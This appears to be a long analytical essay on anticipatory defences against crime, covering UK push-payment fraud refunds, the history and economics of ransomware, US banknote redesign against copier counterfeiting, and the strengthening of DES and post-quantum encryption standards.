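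American law limits a customer's losses from unauthorized payments, but it generally offers no such protection to a customer who is talked into sending the money. When a thief uses a stolen debit card, federal rules limit the customer's loss to $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 after that. The customer can lose this protection by failing to report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

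### Results of the British rule

Victims got back £112 million in the rule's first nine months, according to the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*. By March 2026, after 18 months, the total was £316 million, or 88 percent of eligible losses (PSR 2026). That percentage leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics included most of those claims and found a smaller improvement, from 54 percent of losses reimbursed before the rule to 65 percent after it.

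Making banks pay for fraud may have led them to prevent more of it. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams was 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. UK Finance reports a 19 percent rise for 2025, but it counts cases when banks close them rather than when the scams happen. Victims of investment scams often take more than a year to notice, so many of the scams in the 2025 figures probably happened before the rule took effect. That delay also means Frontier's estimate can't yet show what happened to investment scams.

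The rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that firms with more to lose improved more. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total transfers cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 percent. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved somewhat anyway, but several told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending on prevention.

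Some of the fraud probably moved to other types of payment. Losses through international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, but that increase began before the rule. Frontier estimates the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after the firms' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

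### Whether refunds make customers careless

The usual objection to mandatory refunds is that people who expect their money back will take less care with it. Some might invent a scam and claim for it. The £100 deduction and the requirement to be careful are meant to discourage this.

So far there is little sign that refunds make customers careless. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and the share fell to 2 percent in early 2026. This is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. A January 2025 survey is more persuasive. It found that only 24 percent of consumers knew the rule existed, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. But this also means the objection hasn't been fully tested, and carelessness could grow as more people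 learn about the rule. Banks rejected 0.2 percent of claims as invented, although a few suspect that the true number of invented claims has risen.

UK Finance raises a different objection, that refunds compensate victims but leave the stolen money with organized criminals. It reports that 66 percent of these scams start online and another 17 percent by phone or text, yet only payment firms have to reimburse anyone. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the bill, but the argument follows the logic of the liability shift, which charges whoever could have prevented the fraud. A social media company can remove a fraudulent advertisement before any bank sees a payment. The regulator planned to consult formally on the reimbursement rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

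## Ransomware, described in 1996 and widespread after 2013

Ransomware victims also send the money themselves, but they know they are paying a criminal. In the classic form, the attacker encrypts the victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them, and then sells the key. Two researchers described a strong version of this scheme in 1996 and recommended keeping backups as a defense, which still works against it. Ransomware became a common crime only after 2013.

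### The AIDS disk of 1989

Someone had already tried a cruder version in December 1989, when computer users in several countries received a floppy disk in the post that offered to assess their risk of catching AIDS. Scotland Yard put the number of copies at 10,000 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*. The disk carried a Trojan, a harmful program hidden inside something that looks useful. After about 90 restarts, it made the computer's files unusable and told the owner to renew a software "lease" by sending payment to a post office box in Panama.

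The newspaper reported that the program had destroyed information on thousands of computers. Jim Bates, a programmer who analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it only hid the user's files and scrambled their names, leaving their contents unchanged. It scrambled the names using fixed substitution tables stored in the program, so Bates could work out the tables and reverse the damage. Within weeks he had written two free programs, one to remove the Trojan and one to recover what it had scrambled. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* recounts that police arrested an American, Joseph Popp, who faced 11 charges of blackmail but was mentally unfit to stand trial.

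### Young and Yung's scheme

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, asked whether an attacker could do damage that only the attacker could repair. Public-key encryption makes this possible. The attacker's program contains a public key, which can only lock data, and the attacker keeps the private key needed to unlock it. Ordinary encryption uses the same key for both, so a victim who finds the key in the program can unlock the data.

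According to the paper, a victim with unlimited computing power could repair anything the attacker could, because both can study the same program. But real computers have limited power and would take impossibly long to work out a private key from a public one. So the attacker can undo damage that a victim without a backup can't.

The first victim to buy the private key could still give it to all the others. To prevent this, Young and Yung proposed locking each computer's files with a different random key, then locking that key with the public key. A victim who pays gets back only the key to their own files, which is useless to anyone else. Modern ransomware uses the same design.

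They were less accurate about money. In their example, the attacker locks up electronic cash stored on the victim's computer and demands half of it. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* slightly overstates their foresight by crediting them with predicting that victims would pay in electronic money. They also imagined a virus that spread by itself and displayed the attacker's phone number, although they noted that a public bulletin board would be safer for the attacker. Today's extortionists often break into a company's network themselves and explore it before they lock or steal anything.

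Young and Yung's paper recommended antivirus tools and frequent backups, but it put the most emphasis on controlling and auditing access to encryption tools. This advice has had mixed success. Security software now watches for programs that suddenly encrypt many files. But every phone and web browser now includes encryption, and attackers never needed the victim's tools. The paper's test program carried its own encryption and was under 7,000 bytes.

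### Why the warning had so little effect

The lead time was about ten years rather than 17, because it ends with the first known criminal use and not the first big wave. In 2005 a Trojan called GPCode encrypted files and demanded $100 to $200, and versions from 2006 used public keys. Criminals needed another seven years to make the technique profitable on a large scale.

Young and Yung blame the security profession for wasting that time. In *Cryptovirology*, their 2017 retrospective in Communications of the ACM, they recall people telling them that the scheme gave an attacker nothing more than wiping the disk would, or that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use." Victims did pay, but the skeptics had a point for years, because criminals had no safe way to collect ransoms.

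Banks can trace and block ordinary payments. Around 2010, many criminals used fake infection warnings to scare people into buying worthless antivirus software by credit card. A crackdown on their card processing in 2011 ended most of that trade almost overnight. GPCode's makers used an online currency called e-gold, and US prosecutors charged its operators in 2007. According to Open Forum, large-scale extortion in 1996 still lacked a communication channel that was hard to monitor and a means of payment outside financial regulation. The Tor network, which hides who is talking to whom, provided the channel in 2004, and Bitcoin provided the means of payment from 2009.

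CryptoLocker combined these pieces in September 2013. It encrypted files with a public key, typically demanded about $300 and set a deadline of about three days. It accepted prepaid vouchers as well as bitcoin, so cryptocurrency probably doesn't fully explain its success. By 2013 far more people also kept valuable files on computers that were always online. In mid-2014 police disrupted the network that distributed CryptoLocker, and security firms then offered victims free keys, but other criminals had already begun to copy it.

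Before CryptoLocker, ransomware had caused few losses that would justify spending on a defense. A security practitioner writing for the software company Ivanti could not recall any ransomware reports from nearly 800 business customers between 1996 and 2005. This is one person's memory, but it fits the rest of the record. According to Kaspersky, the dominant kind of extortion program from 2007 to 2010 only blocked access to the computer. It left the files intact, and recovery software could deal with it. Companies made backups because disks fail, but they had little reason to keep them where an intruder couldn't reach them.

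The people who could prevent attacks also often did not bear the losses. A software company that sold a vulnerable program generally lost nothing when a criminal locked its customers' files, and no rule like the card networks' liability shift made it cover the damage. This explains insecure software better than it explains missing backups, since a company without backups was mostly risking its own money. Similarly, a victim who pays a ransom may get its files back, but the money helps to finance attacks on others. Trent (2026) argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that insurance and professional recovery services have helped turn extortion into a lasting business.

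### WannaCry

Ransomware was well known by 2017, but a working defense still failed to reach many people in time. The US National Security Agency had found a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit. On May 12, a program called WannaCry began using the exploit to spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment. It locked more than 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries.

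The patch was two months old by then, and it protected computers that had it from this way of spreading. Young and Yung blamed the damage on people who were not diligent enough about patching. That is partly fair, but an update can break specialized software, and a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever it likes. Windows XP users had no free patch until the day after the outbreak began, because Microsoft had ended general support for XP in 2014.

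A British researcher slowed the WannaCry outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before locking a computer. By then hospitals in England were canceling thousands of appointments. Their patients had no say in whether the agency reported the flaw or the hospitals installed the patch. The program's makers collected only about $140,000.

### Backups and the turn to data theft

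The main defense today is a backup that an intruder can't reach. Some organizations keep a copy offline, on a device with no connection to the network. Others use immutable storage, which blocks any change or deletion for a set period. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to backups that were unavailable when needed. Veeam sells backup software and benefits from this finding, but the details are plausible. Most of these victims had backups but had not tested them properly. Some attackers also reduce the frequency of backups and wait for the good copies to expire before locking anything.

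Restoring from backup is slow because the victim must first make sure the intruder has gone, which can take four or five days. Recovery with a purchased decryption key is also slow, taking eight days on average in cases handled by Coveware, an incident-response company that Veeam owns.

Free decryption tools help some victims, as they did in 1990. Europol, the Dutch police and two security companies started the No More Ransom website in 2016 to distribute them. The tools depend on a criminal's mistake or on keys that police or researchers have obtained. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives the example of VolkLocker, whose faulty encryption let some victims recover their files without paying. Victims of a correct version of Young and Yung's scheme cannot recover their files this way.

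As backups improved, many extortionists began copying files and threatening to publish them, which a backup can't prevent. Data theft featured in 76 percent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, according to that quarter's edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. Attackers still encrypt data, though. In an annual survey of organizations by the security company Sophos (2026), 56 percent of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, up from 50 percent a year earlier.

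This shift has only partly worked for the criminals. The Clop gang stole data from more than 100 organizations in early 2023, and close to 20 percent of them paid. A few months later it hit more than 2,000 organizations through another file-transfer program, and about 2.5 percent paid. In a similar campaign that began in 2024, no victims paid. A victim who buys a decryption key can test it at once, whereas a victim of data theft gets only a promise that the criminal will delete the files.

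In February 2024, police took over the servers of LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, which had attacked about 7,000 victims in two years. Investigators found that the gang had broken such promises and had not deliberately deleted any stolen data since 2022, whether or not the victim paid. More recently, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked chat logs from a gang that specializes in robbing law firms. The logs identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

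### Takedowns, sanctions and payment bans

Breaking up gangs has not reduced the number of attacks. Criminals can join another gang or work alone, and some now run extortion with the help of AI agents. By one count, as many as 85 extortion groups were active in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases, while *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity reached new highs.

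Police and governments have therefore also targeted services that many gangs share. In May 2025, an international police operation called Endgame seized servers used to distribute the malware that lets gangs into a victim's network. The United States sanctioned several companies that rent servers to criminals, including Zservers in February 2025 and Aeza in July. Chainalysis thinks these measures have raised criminals' costs but haven't drastically reduced the volume of attacks. Sanctions can also work as a partial payment ban, because American victims may be breaking the law if they pay a sanctioned gang, and they often can't be sure who attacked them.

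In 2021 North Carolina barred its state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other organizations to report if they intend to pay.

The case for banning ransom payments is that each one helps the payer but harms later victims, so too many victims will pay if they are free to choose. Public bodies are an obvious place to start, since 72 percent of state and local governments paid in the 2026 Sophos survey, more than in any other sector. The case against a ban is clearest for hospitals. Veeam cites research that found death rates 35 to 41 percent higher when ransomware hit a hospital, and a manager may have no quick way to restore care except to pay.

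It is also doubtful that banning only public bodies from paying ransoms would deter attackers. Chainalysis describes attackers as opportunists who break in wherever they find an exposed system, without consistently favoring any sector. If so, the ban would save public money but might not spare many public bodies from attack.

### How much victims pay

Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024 and a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023. It can trace these payments because bitcoin's transaction record is public and most ransoms are still paid in bitcoin, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). The totals grow over time as analysts identify more accounts that belong to extortionists. The 2024 figure started at $813 million and rose 10 percent within a year. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed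 $900 million, which would erase the apparent fall from 2024.

Estimates of how many victims pay differ much more. The Coveware column below gives yearly averages from the company's own cases, and the Chainalysis column comes from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Share paying, Coveware | Share paying, Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | – |
| 2020 | 70% | – |
| 2021 | 49% | – |
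| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% |

Coveware's payment rate fell to a record low of 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to just over 20 percent in the third. Survey figures are much higher. Sophos found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, and SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites a Proofpoint survey that put the global share at 54 percent.

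Coveware and Sophos disagree partly because they count different victims. Coveware's clients have hired a firm that generally advises against paying, and Veeam says Coveware's figures do not represent the whole market. Those figures also include victims of data theft without encryption, only 15 percent of whom paid in the second quarter of 2026. Sophos counts victims whose files the attacker encrypted, and the share who paid has stayed near 50 percent for four years. Part of the recent decline in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect the spread of data theft rather than more victims with encrypted files refusing to pay.

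The sudden drop in the Chainalysis column is the least reliable change. Claimed attacks rose 50 percent in 2025, but the claims come from the gangs' own websites, where some gangs reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists. If Chainalysis divided payments by claimed victims, the extra claims alone would have cut a rate of 64 percent to about 43 percent.

There is better evidence that the payments victims still make have grown. The average payment reported by Coveware rose from $12,762 in early 2019 to $1,025,278 in the third quarter of 2026. A few huge ransoms can distort an average, but the median was also high, at $400,000.

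Ransoms are a small part of the harm. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production lines in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion, about three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year.

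## Banknotes redesigned for the color copier

Young and Yung's warning about ransomware had little effect for years. American officials received a similar warning about color copiers in the early 1980s, and they paid for more research and then slowly changed the banknotes. People had begun counterfeiting with copiers by the time the first new notes came out, but the amounts were still small.

Before the copier, a counterfeiter generally needed a printing press, special supplies and a lot of skill. To recover his costs he had to print many notes, which usually gave the Secret Service, the agency that investigates counterfeiting, enough leads to find him. With a good color copier, he would need neither the skill nor the large print run. An office worker could copy a few notes after hours and spend them, leaving investigators almost no leads.

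### Ten years of warnings

Starting in 1983, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, and the Federal Reserve, which issues them, sponsored a series of studies on this threat. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), every study concluded that copiers and printers were becoming so good and so cheap that the notes would soon need better protection. The Council, which advises the US government on science, had published earlier reports in 1985 and 1987.

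In 1985 only two companies sold color copiers, and the machines cost more than $40,000. The Council nevertheless told the government to start redesigning the notes "at once," so that defenses would be in place by the end of the decade. It recommended a security thread, a watermark and shading made of dots of different sizes. In its second report, two years later, the Council again told the government to start at once.

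The Bureau added a security thread and microprinting, which is lettering too small to read without a magnifier, to its 1990 series. The Federal Reserve began issuing the $100 note of that series in August 1991, after copier counterfeiting had begun. Counterfeits made on office copiers came to $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. Between October 1992 and June 1993, the Secret Service also recorded 205 cases of ink-jet counterfeiting, having seen only a few such notes before. Those cases involved just 2,283 notes with a face value of about $66,000, and more than half of the cases involved $20 notes.

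The National Research Council calculated in 1993 that if these counterfeits kept doubling every year, they would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion by 2000. It offered this as an illustration and expected the government to act long before then. Its committee considered casual counterfeiters a greater threat than professionals because there could be so many of them and they would be hard to trace.

### Why a copy goes wrong

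A copier shines light on a note and records what the surface reflects. It therefore misses anything visible only when light comes through the paper, and cannot reproduce a color that changes with the viewing angle. The table covers the main features added to the $100 note in the 1990s.

| Feature | Series | What goes wrong in a copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security thread | 1990 | The thread is inside the paper, where reflected light doesn't show it | Somebody has to hold the note up to a light |
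| Microprinting | 1990 | The letters blur | Sharper machines can reproduce them |
| Watermark | 1996 | The image shows only with light behind it | Somebody has to hold the note up to a light |
| Color-shifting ink | 1996 | The copy stays one color when tilted, while the real ink turns from green to black | Somebody has to tilt the note |
| Fine concentric lines | 1996 | The lines blur or form false patterns | Sharper machines may cope better |

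The false patterns arise because a scanner measures the note at regularly spaced points. If the printed lines have nearly the same spacing, the lines and points drift in and out of alignment, and the copy shows broad bands that are not on the original. A striped shirt can shimmer on television for the same reason. The National Research Council calls such a feature active because it interferes with the copying, whereas a passive feature, such as the thread, is just hard to reproduce.

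The new features supplemented an older defense, the feel of the note. The Bureau prints notes on cotton and linen paper by the intaglio process, in which a press forces the paper into ink-filled grooves in an engraved plate at a pressure of at least 7,500 pounds per square inch. This leaves raised lines of ink on the paper. Many cashiers recognize a counterfeit by touch before they look at it closely.

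In 1993 the Council's committee found that copiers coming onto the market could already reproduce the microprinting on the 1990 series, and the Bureau's presses could not print it any smaller. The thread was a better defense, but most people didn't know it was there.

For the next redesign, the committee assessed each candidate feature on protection and practicality. For protection, it asked whether people could recognize the feature by sight or touch, whether it resisted copying, whether a counterfeiter could imitate it by other means and whether a machine could read it. For practicality, it asked whether the Bureau could obtain and manufacture the feature, how running costs would change, whether the feature would survive wear and how much new equipment it would require. The committee gave these eight points different weights because a feature checked by cashiers has to be easy to see, while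 one read by vending machines does not.

No single security feature was best on every criterion. Holograms would stop a casual counterfeiter, but they wore badly on flexible paper and even a semiprofessional could imitate them. Color-shifting ink lasted longer, but it worked only if people tilted the note. The committee therefore recommended combining several features, though few enough that the public could keep track of them.

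The $100 note issued in March 1996 combined color-shifting ink, a watermark, fine-line printing and a new thread that glows red under ultraviolet light. It was the first major change to the design of American currency in 66 years, according to *The Issuance of Series-1996 $100 Federal Reserve Notes* (Allison and Pianalto, 1997). Murphy, Dubbel and Benson report in *The Securities Technology Institute for Counterfeit Deterrence* that a typical note cost the Federal Reserve about 3.5 cents and the new $100 cost only slightly more.

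### Copiers and software that refuse banknotes

Some copiers of the early 1990s could already recognize banknotes and refuse to copy them. The 1993 committee considered this a weak first line of defense because each machine stored only a limited number of designs, someone who knew electronics could probably get around the control, and many machines didn't have it. The committee saw more promise in a distinctive mark that all currencies might share, so that a machine would need to look for only that mark. It also suggested investigating whether copiers should hide their serial number in every page they printed, which would let police trace a counterfeit to the copier that made it.

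In May 2000, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries authorized work on an international system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit banknotes. The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) called on industry to support it. The central banks working on the system became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. It had 27 members when it announced the finished system in March 2004 and has 36 now, according to the group's *About CBCDG*.

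The system prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected banknote, much as safeguards in AI image generators block some requests. The group gave its code to companies for free, and several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. This was unusual, because the companies had to spend effort on a crime that cost them almost nothing. In 2004 the European Central Bank pressed for European Union rules requiring manufacturers and importers to include the system, as reported in The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*.

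Many customers first heard of the system in January 2004, when the press reported that the latest version of Adobe Photoshop, a popular image editor, would not open pictures of currency. Adobe had been selling that version since October. The central banks had asked the company not to publicize the code, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*. The Federal Reserve declined to say how many companies used the code, citing confidentiality agreements.

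Secrecy may slow people who want to defeat the detection. But it also meant Adobe's customers weren't told about a restriction in the program they had bought, and it makes the system's contribution very hard for outsiders to measure.

The software also blocks some lawful work. Many countries allow people to reproduce banknotes under certain conditions, for example to illustrate an article, but the software cannot determine what a picture is for. The central banks responded by supplying approved images on request where the system gets in the way. They also said that the system could not track what anyone did with a computer, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*. Lawful users still bear the fairly small burden of having to ask permission.

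The blocks probably stop some people who would copy a note on impulse. They are much weaker against anyone determined, because ways around them circulate online, as the National Research Council pointed out in 2006.

### What happened to counterfeiting

Counterfeiters did move to digital equipment. Computers and color printers produced less than half of 1 percent of the counterfeits passed in the United States in 1995 and 39 percent in fiscal 2001, according to a Secret Service agent cited in Fox News' *Counterfeit Cash on the Rise*. (Allison and Pianalto give 7 percent for 1995, presumably because they also count notes made on color copiers.) The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that digital methods accounted for 54 percent in 2005. A few years later, they accounted for nearly 60 percent of the $88.7 million in counterfeits recovered in one year, according to Nextgov's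 *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

The amounts stayed far below the 1993 illustration. Americans accepted about $2 million in counterfeits from copiers and scanners in fiscal 1995 and about $31 million in ink-jet and copier counterfeits in fiscal 2005. The 2005 total was about fifteen times larger, but it came to roughly 10 cents per person.

Counterfeits are rare. *Is That Real?* estimates that there were 5 counterfeits per million U.S. notes in circulation in 2002, and 30 per million for the $100 note. It puts the euro at 65 per million, the British pound at 160 and the Canadian dollar at 1,000. All of these estimates come from De La Rue, a company that prints banknotes. Canadians could buy the same printers, which suggests that the U.S. dollar could have had a much higher counterfeiting rate. However, the countries also differed in policing, and many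 U.S. dollars sit in savings abroad, where nobody is passing counterfeits.

The latest estimate is that about one in 80,000 notes in the United States is counterfeit, and at most one in 40,000 (Judson, 2025, *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*). One in 80,000 is 12.5 per million, higher than the 5 per million estimated for 2002, but the two figures come from different methods. The Treasury, using methods closer to Judson's, estimated one in 10,000 for 2005. Part of the drop since then comes from a change in assumptions, because investigators are now more confident that a typical counterfeit lasts only about a month before it is caught.

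The Federal Reserve's inspections provide a more consistent series. The table combines those results with the Secret Service's figures for counterfeits that people in the United States accepted as real.

| Fiscal year | Suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes inspected | Counterfeits passed in the United States, all notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56.7 | – |
| 2000 | 41.3 | $39.7 million |
| 2004 | 21.1 | $43.4 million |
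| 2012 | 12.3 | $80.6 million |
| 2023 | 7.6 | $102.0 million |

Counterfeits fell as a share of currency even though their total value rose, because the value of genuine currency more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2023. The Atlanta Fed (2025) reports that Judson attributes the decline to more secure notes and better public education. Judson cautions that nobody can know for certain how much each contributed.

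The Federal Reserve found 71 counterfeits per million $100 notes in 1991 and 75 per million in 1995, even though three-quarters of the $100 notes in circulation by then belonged to the 1990 series. That series' thread and microprinting may have prevented an increase, but they did not bring the rate down. The rate then fell steadily as the 1996 design and its successors spread. Police work probably also helped, since seizures of counterfeit dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005 after the Secret Service closed large operations, particularly in Colombia.

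We can learn little about copiers from this series, because most counterfeit $100 notes come from professionals with printing presses. Amateurs prefer the $20 note. Counterfeit $20 notes cost Americans $14 million in fiscal 2023, and nearly 90 percent of counterfeits of $20 or less were of low quality. Such notes generally pass only when nobody looks at them carefully. Some shops have machines that can detect counterfeits, but they tell staff not to challenge customers because they would rather take a small loss than risk a fight.

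### Whether the defense came first

The redesigned notes came after the attacks had started. The National Research Council dates the first casual counterfeiting on color copiers to the mid-1980s, so the warnings of 1983 gave the government at most a few years of lead time. The 1990 series did not make up half of all $100 notes until August 1993, so the defense lag was about eight years, and it was longer for the stronger 1996 design.

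But the $100 note still qualifies as an anticipatory defense, because copier counterfeiting remained small while the new designs spread. When the Federal Reserve issued the 1996 design, Allison and Pianalto judged the threat from scanners and copiers "not yet critical." They expected the new design to make up three-quarters of $100 notes by early 2000. American losses from copier counterfeiting had never been large enough to count as a crime harvest.

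The case is weaker for the $20 note. Amateur counterfeiters already favored it in 1993, but the government redesigned the $100 note first and added similar features to other notes later. Starting with the $100 note protected the dollar's reputation abroad, where people held about two-thirds of all $100 notes, but it did less to stop the casual counterfeiters whom the 1993 committee feared most.

The United States also redesigned its notes later than most industrialized countries, which had recently done so by 1993. That year, dollars accounted for 87.6 percent of the counterfeiting cases that Interpol, the international police organization, was investigating. The dollar's popularity partly explains that share. But dollars from before 1996 also had significantly fewer protections than many other currencies, according to Judson and Porter's *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency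 in Circulation Worldwide*.

The United States has never recalled or invalidated a banknote, so counterfeiters could also avoid the new features by imitating an older design, much as card criminals could fall back on the magnetic stripe. Britain, by contrast, ended the old £50 note's status as legal tender in September 1996, about 29 months after introducing a new one. Allison and Pianalto thought a similar deadline would disrupt millions of people abroad who kept their savings in dollars, and might make them doubt whether dollars were worth holding. Keeping old notes valid was probably the right choice, since copier counterfeits were still rare.

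### What control over the notes made possible

The government could replace old notes quickly without a recall because so many of them returned to the Federal Reserve. Commercial banks deposit surplus cash there, and each year in the early 1990s these deposits included $100 notes equal to more than 30 percent of the worldwide total. The Federal Reserve kept the old notes and paid out new ones. Within two years of the 1990 series' launch, half of all $100 notes were from that series. The new notes spread much faster than the immobilizer had, and people didn't have to buy anything or make an appointment to get them.

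The Federal Reserve also gave banks a reason to look for counterfeits by charging them for any it found in their deposits. Ordinary people have less reason to look, and may prefer not to, because anyone who recognizes a counterfeit must hand it over without compensation.

Control over design was just as important. By law, the Bureau designs each note, the Treasury secretary approves it, and the Bureau sells the printed notes to the Federal Reserve. No competitor could offer a cheaper, less secure dollar. Central banks lacked this control over software, so they had to ask private companies for help with the software blocks.

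Money was not a serious obstacle either, because the government had far more to lose from a collapse in confidence in the dollar than from counterfeiting itself. Dollars held abroad work like an interest-free loan to the United States, worth perhaps as much as $15 billion a year in the mid-1990s, while counterfeits passed in the country cost about $30 million a year. The government could therefore justify paying for protection before the losses grew. It also funded continuing research, including an institute founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1994 to develop new security features and watch for new copying technology.

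Even so, the redesign was slow. The Council recommended a thread and a watermark in 1985, but the thread reached the public in 1991 and the watermark in 1996. New notes had to work in existing vending machines and cash machines, and Murphy and colleagues describe a process that also included consulting Congress, transit systems, focus groups and advocates for people with special needs. Copiers improved gradually enough to allow time for this. In 1993, a color copier still cost $13,500.

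## Encryption standards strengthened in advance

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) protected it against an attack that did not become public for more than a decade. IBM developed DES, a cipher that scrambles data with a secret key, around 1974, and the US government made it a national standard in 1977. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a general way to break ciphers of this type. It worked surprisingly badly against DES because IBM had known about the technique since 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it.

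### How DES resisted the attack

DES scrambles eight bytes at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the data through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. To use differential cryptanalysis, an attacker must get messages of his own choosing encrypted with the victim's key. He picks two messages that differ in a particular way and compares the encrypted results. In a real cipher, some differences get through a round more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs, he can test guesses about the part of the key used in the last round, because the expected pattern stands out only when the guess is right.

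IBM chose the S-boxes so that differences would rarely get through. Under one of its rules, of the 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box that differ in a given way, no more than eight may produce the same output difference. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found gets through two rounds about once in 234 tries. An attack on the full cipher needs this to happen six times in a row, which has odds of about one in 160 trillion. Their best attack therefore needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages of eight bytes each.

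The attack on DES would require a bank to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes, or a million gigabytes, of a stranger's data, which no bank would do. Coppersmith gives this figure in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, a 1994 account from inside IBM that made the design rules public. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, lacked comparable protection and fared much worse. Biham and Shamir could break versions of it with up to 31 rounds faster than by trying every key.

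The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy's report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked IBM to keep the method secret. Coppersmith explained that the method was powerful against many ciphers. Secrecy may have protected users of those weaker ciphers for a while, but it also left the designers of new ones, such as FEAL, without a warning. It also added to suspicion that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, because IBM could not publish the rules that would have answered its critics.

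### The key was too short

DES also had an obvious weakness in its short key. The key was 56 bits long, which allows 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1977 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all of them in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

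Users strengthened DES by running it three times with different keys, a method called triple DES. The government held an open contest for a successor and in 2001 adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose keys have at least 128 bits. US agencies could still encrypt with triple DES until the end of 2023, so the changeover took 22 years.

### Shor's algorithm

Before a browser and a website can use a cipher such as AES, they have to agree on a shared key. They do this with public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. These methods also provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it.

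In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His algorithm looks for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 2 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 to the second power is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on all the powers in combination and make the wrong cycle lengths cancel out, so that a measurement probably reveals the right one. A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

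Quantum computers are still far too small to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. The largest number that one has factored with Shor's algorithm is 21, according to the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026). In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking such a key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but by 2025 the estimate had fallen below one million.

### The contest and the new standards

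The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest for replacements in December 2016. Teams from around the world submitted 82 designs, and anyone could try to break them. Some designs failed late. One of them, SIKE, had been in the contest for almost five years when two researchers in Belgium found a way in 2022 to break it completely in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

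NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on graph paper, but in that many dimensions it seems extremely hard, even for a quantum computer.

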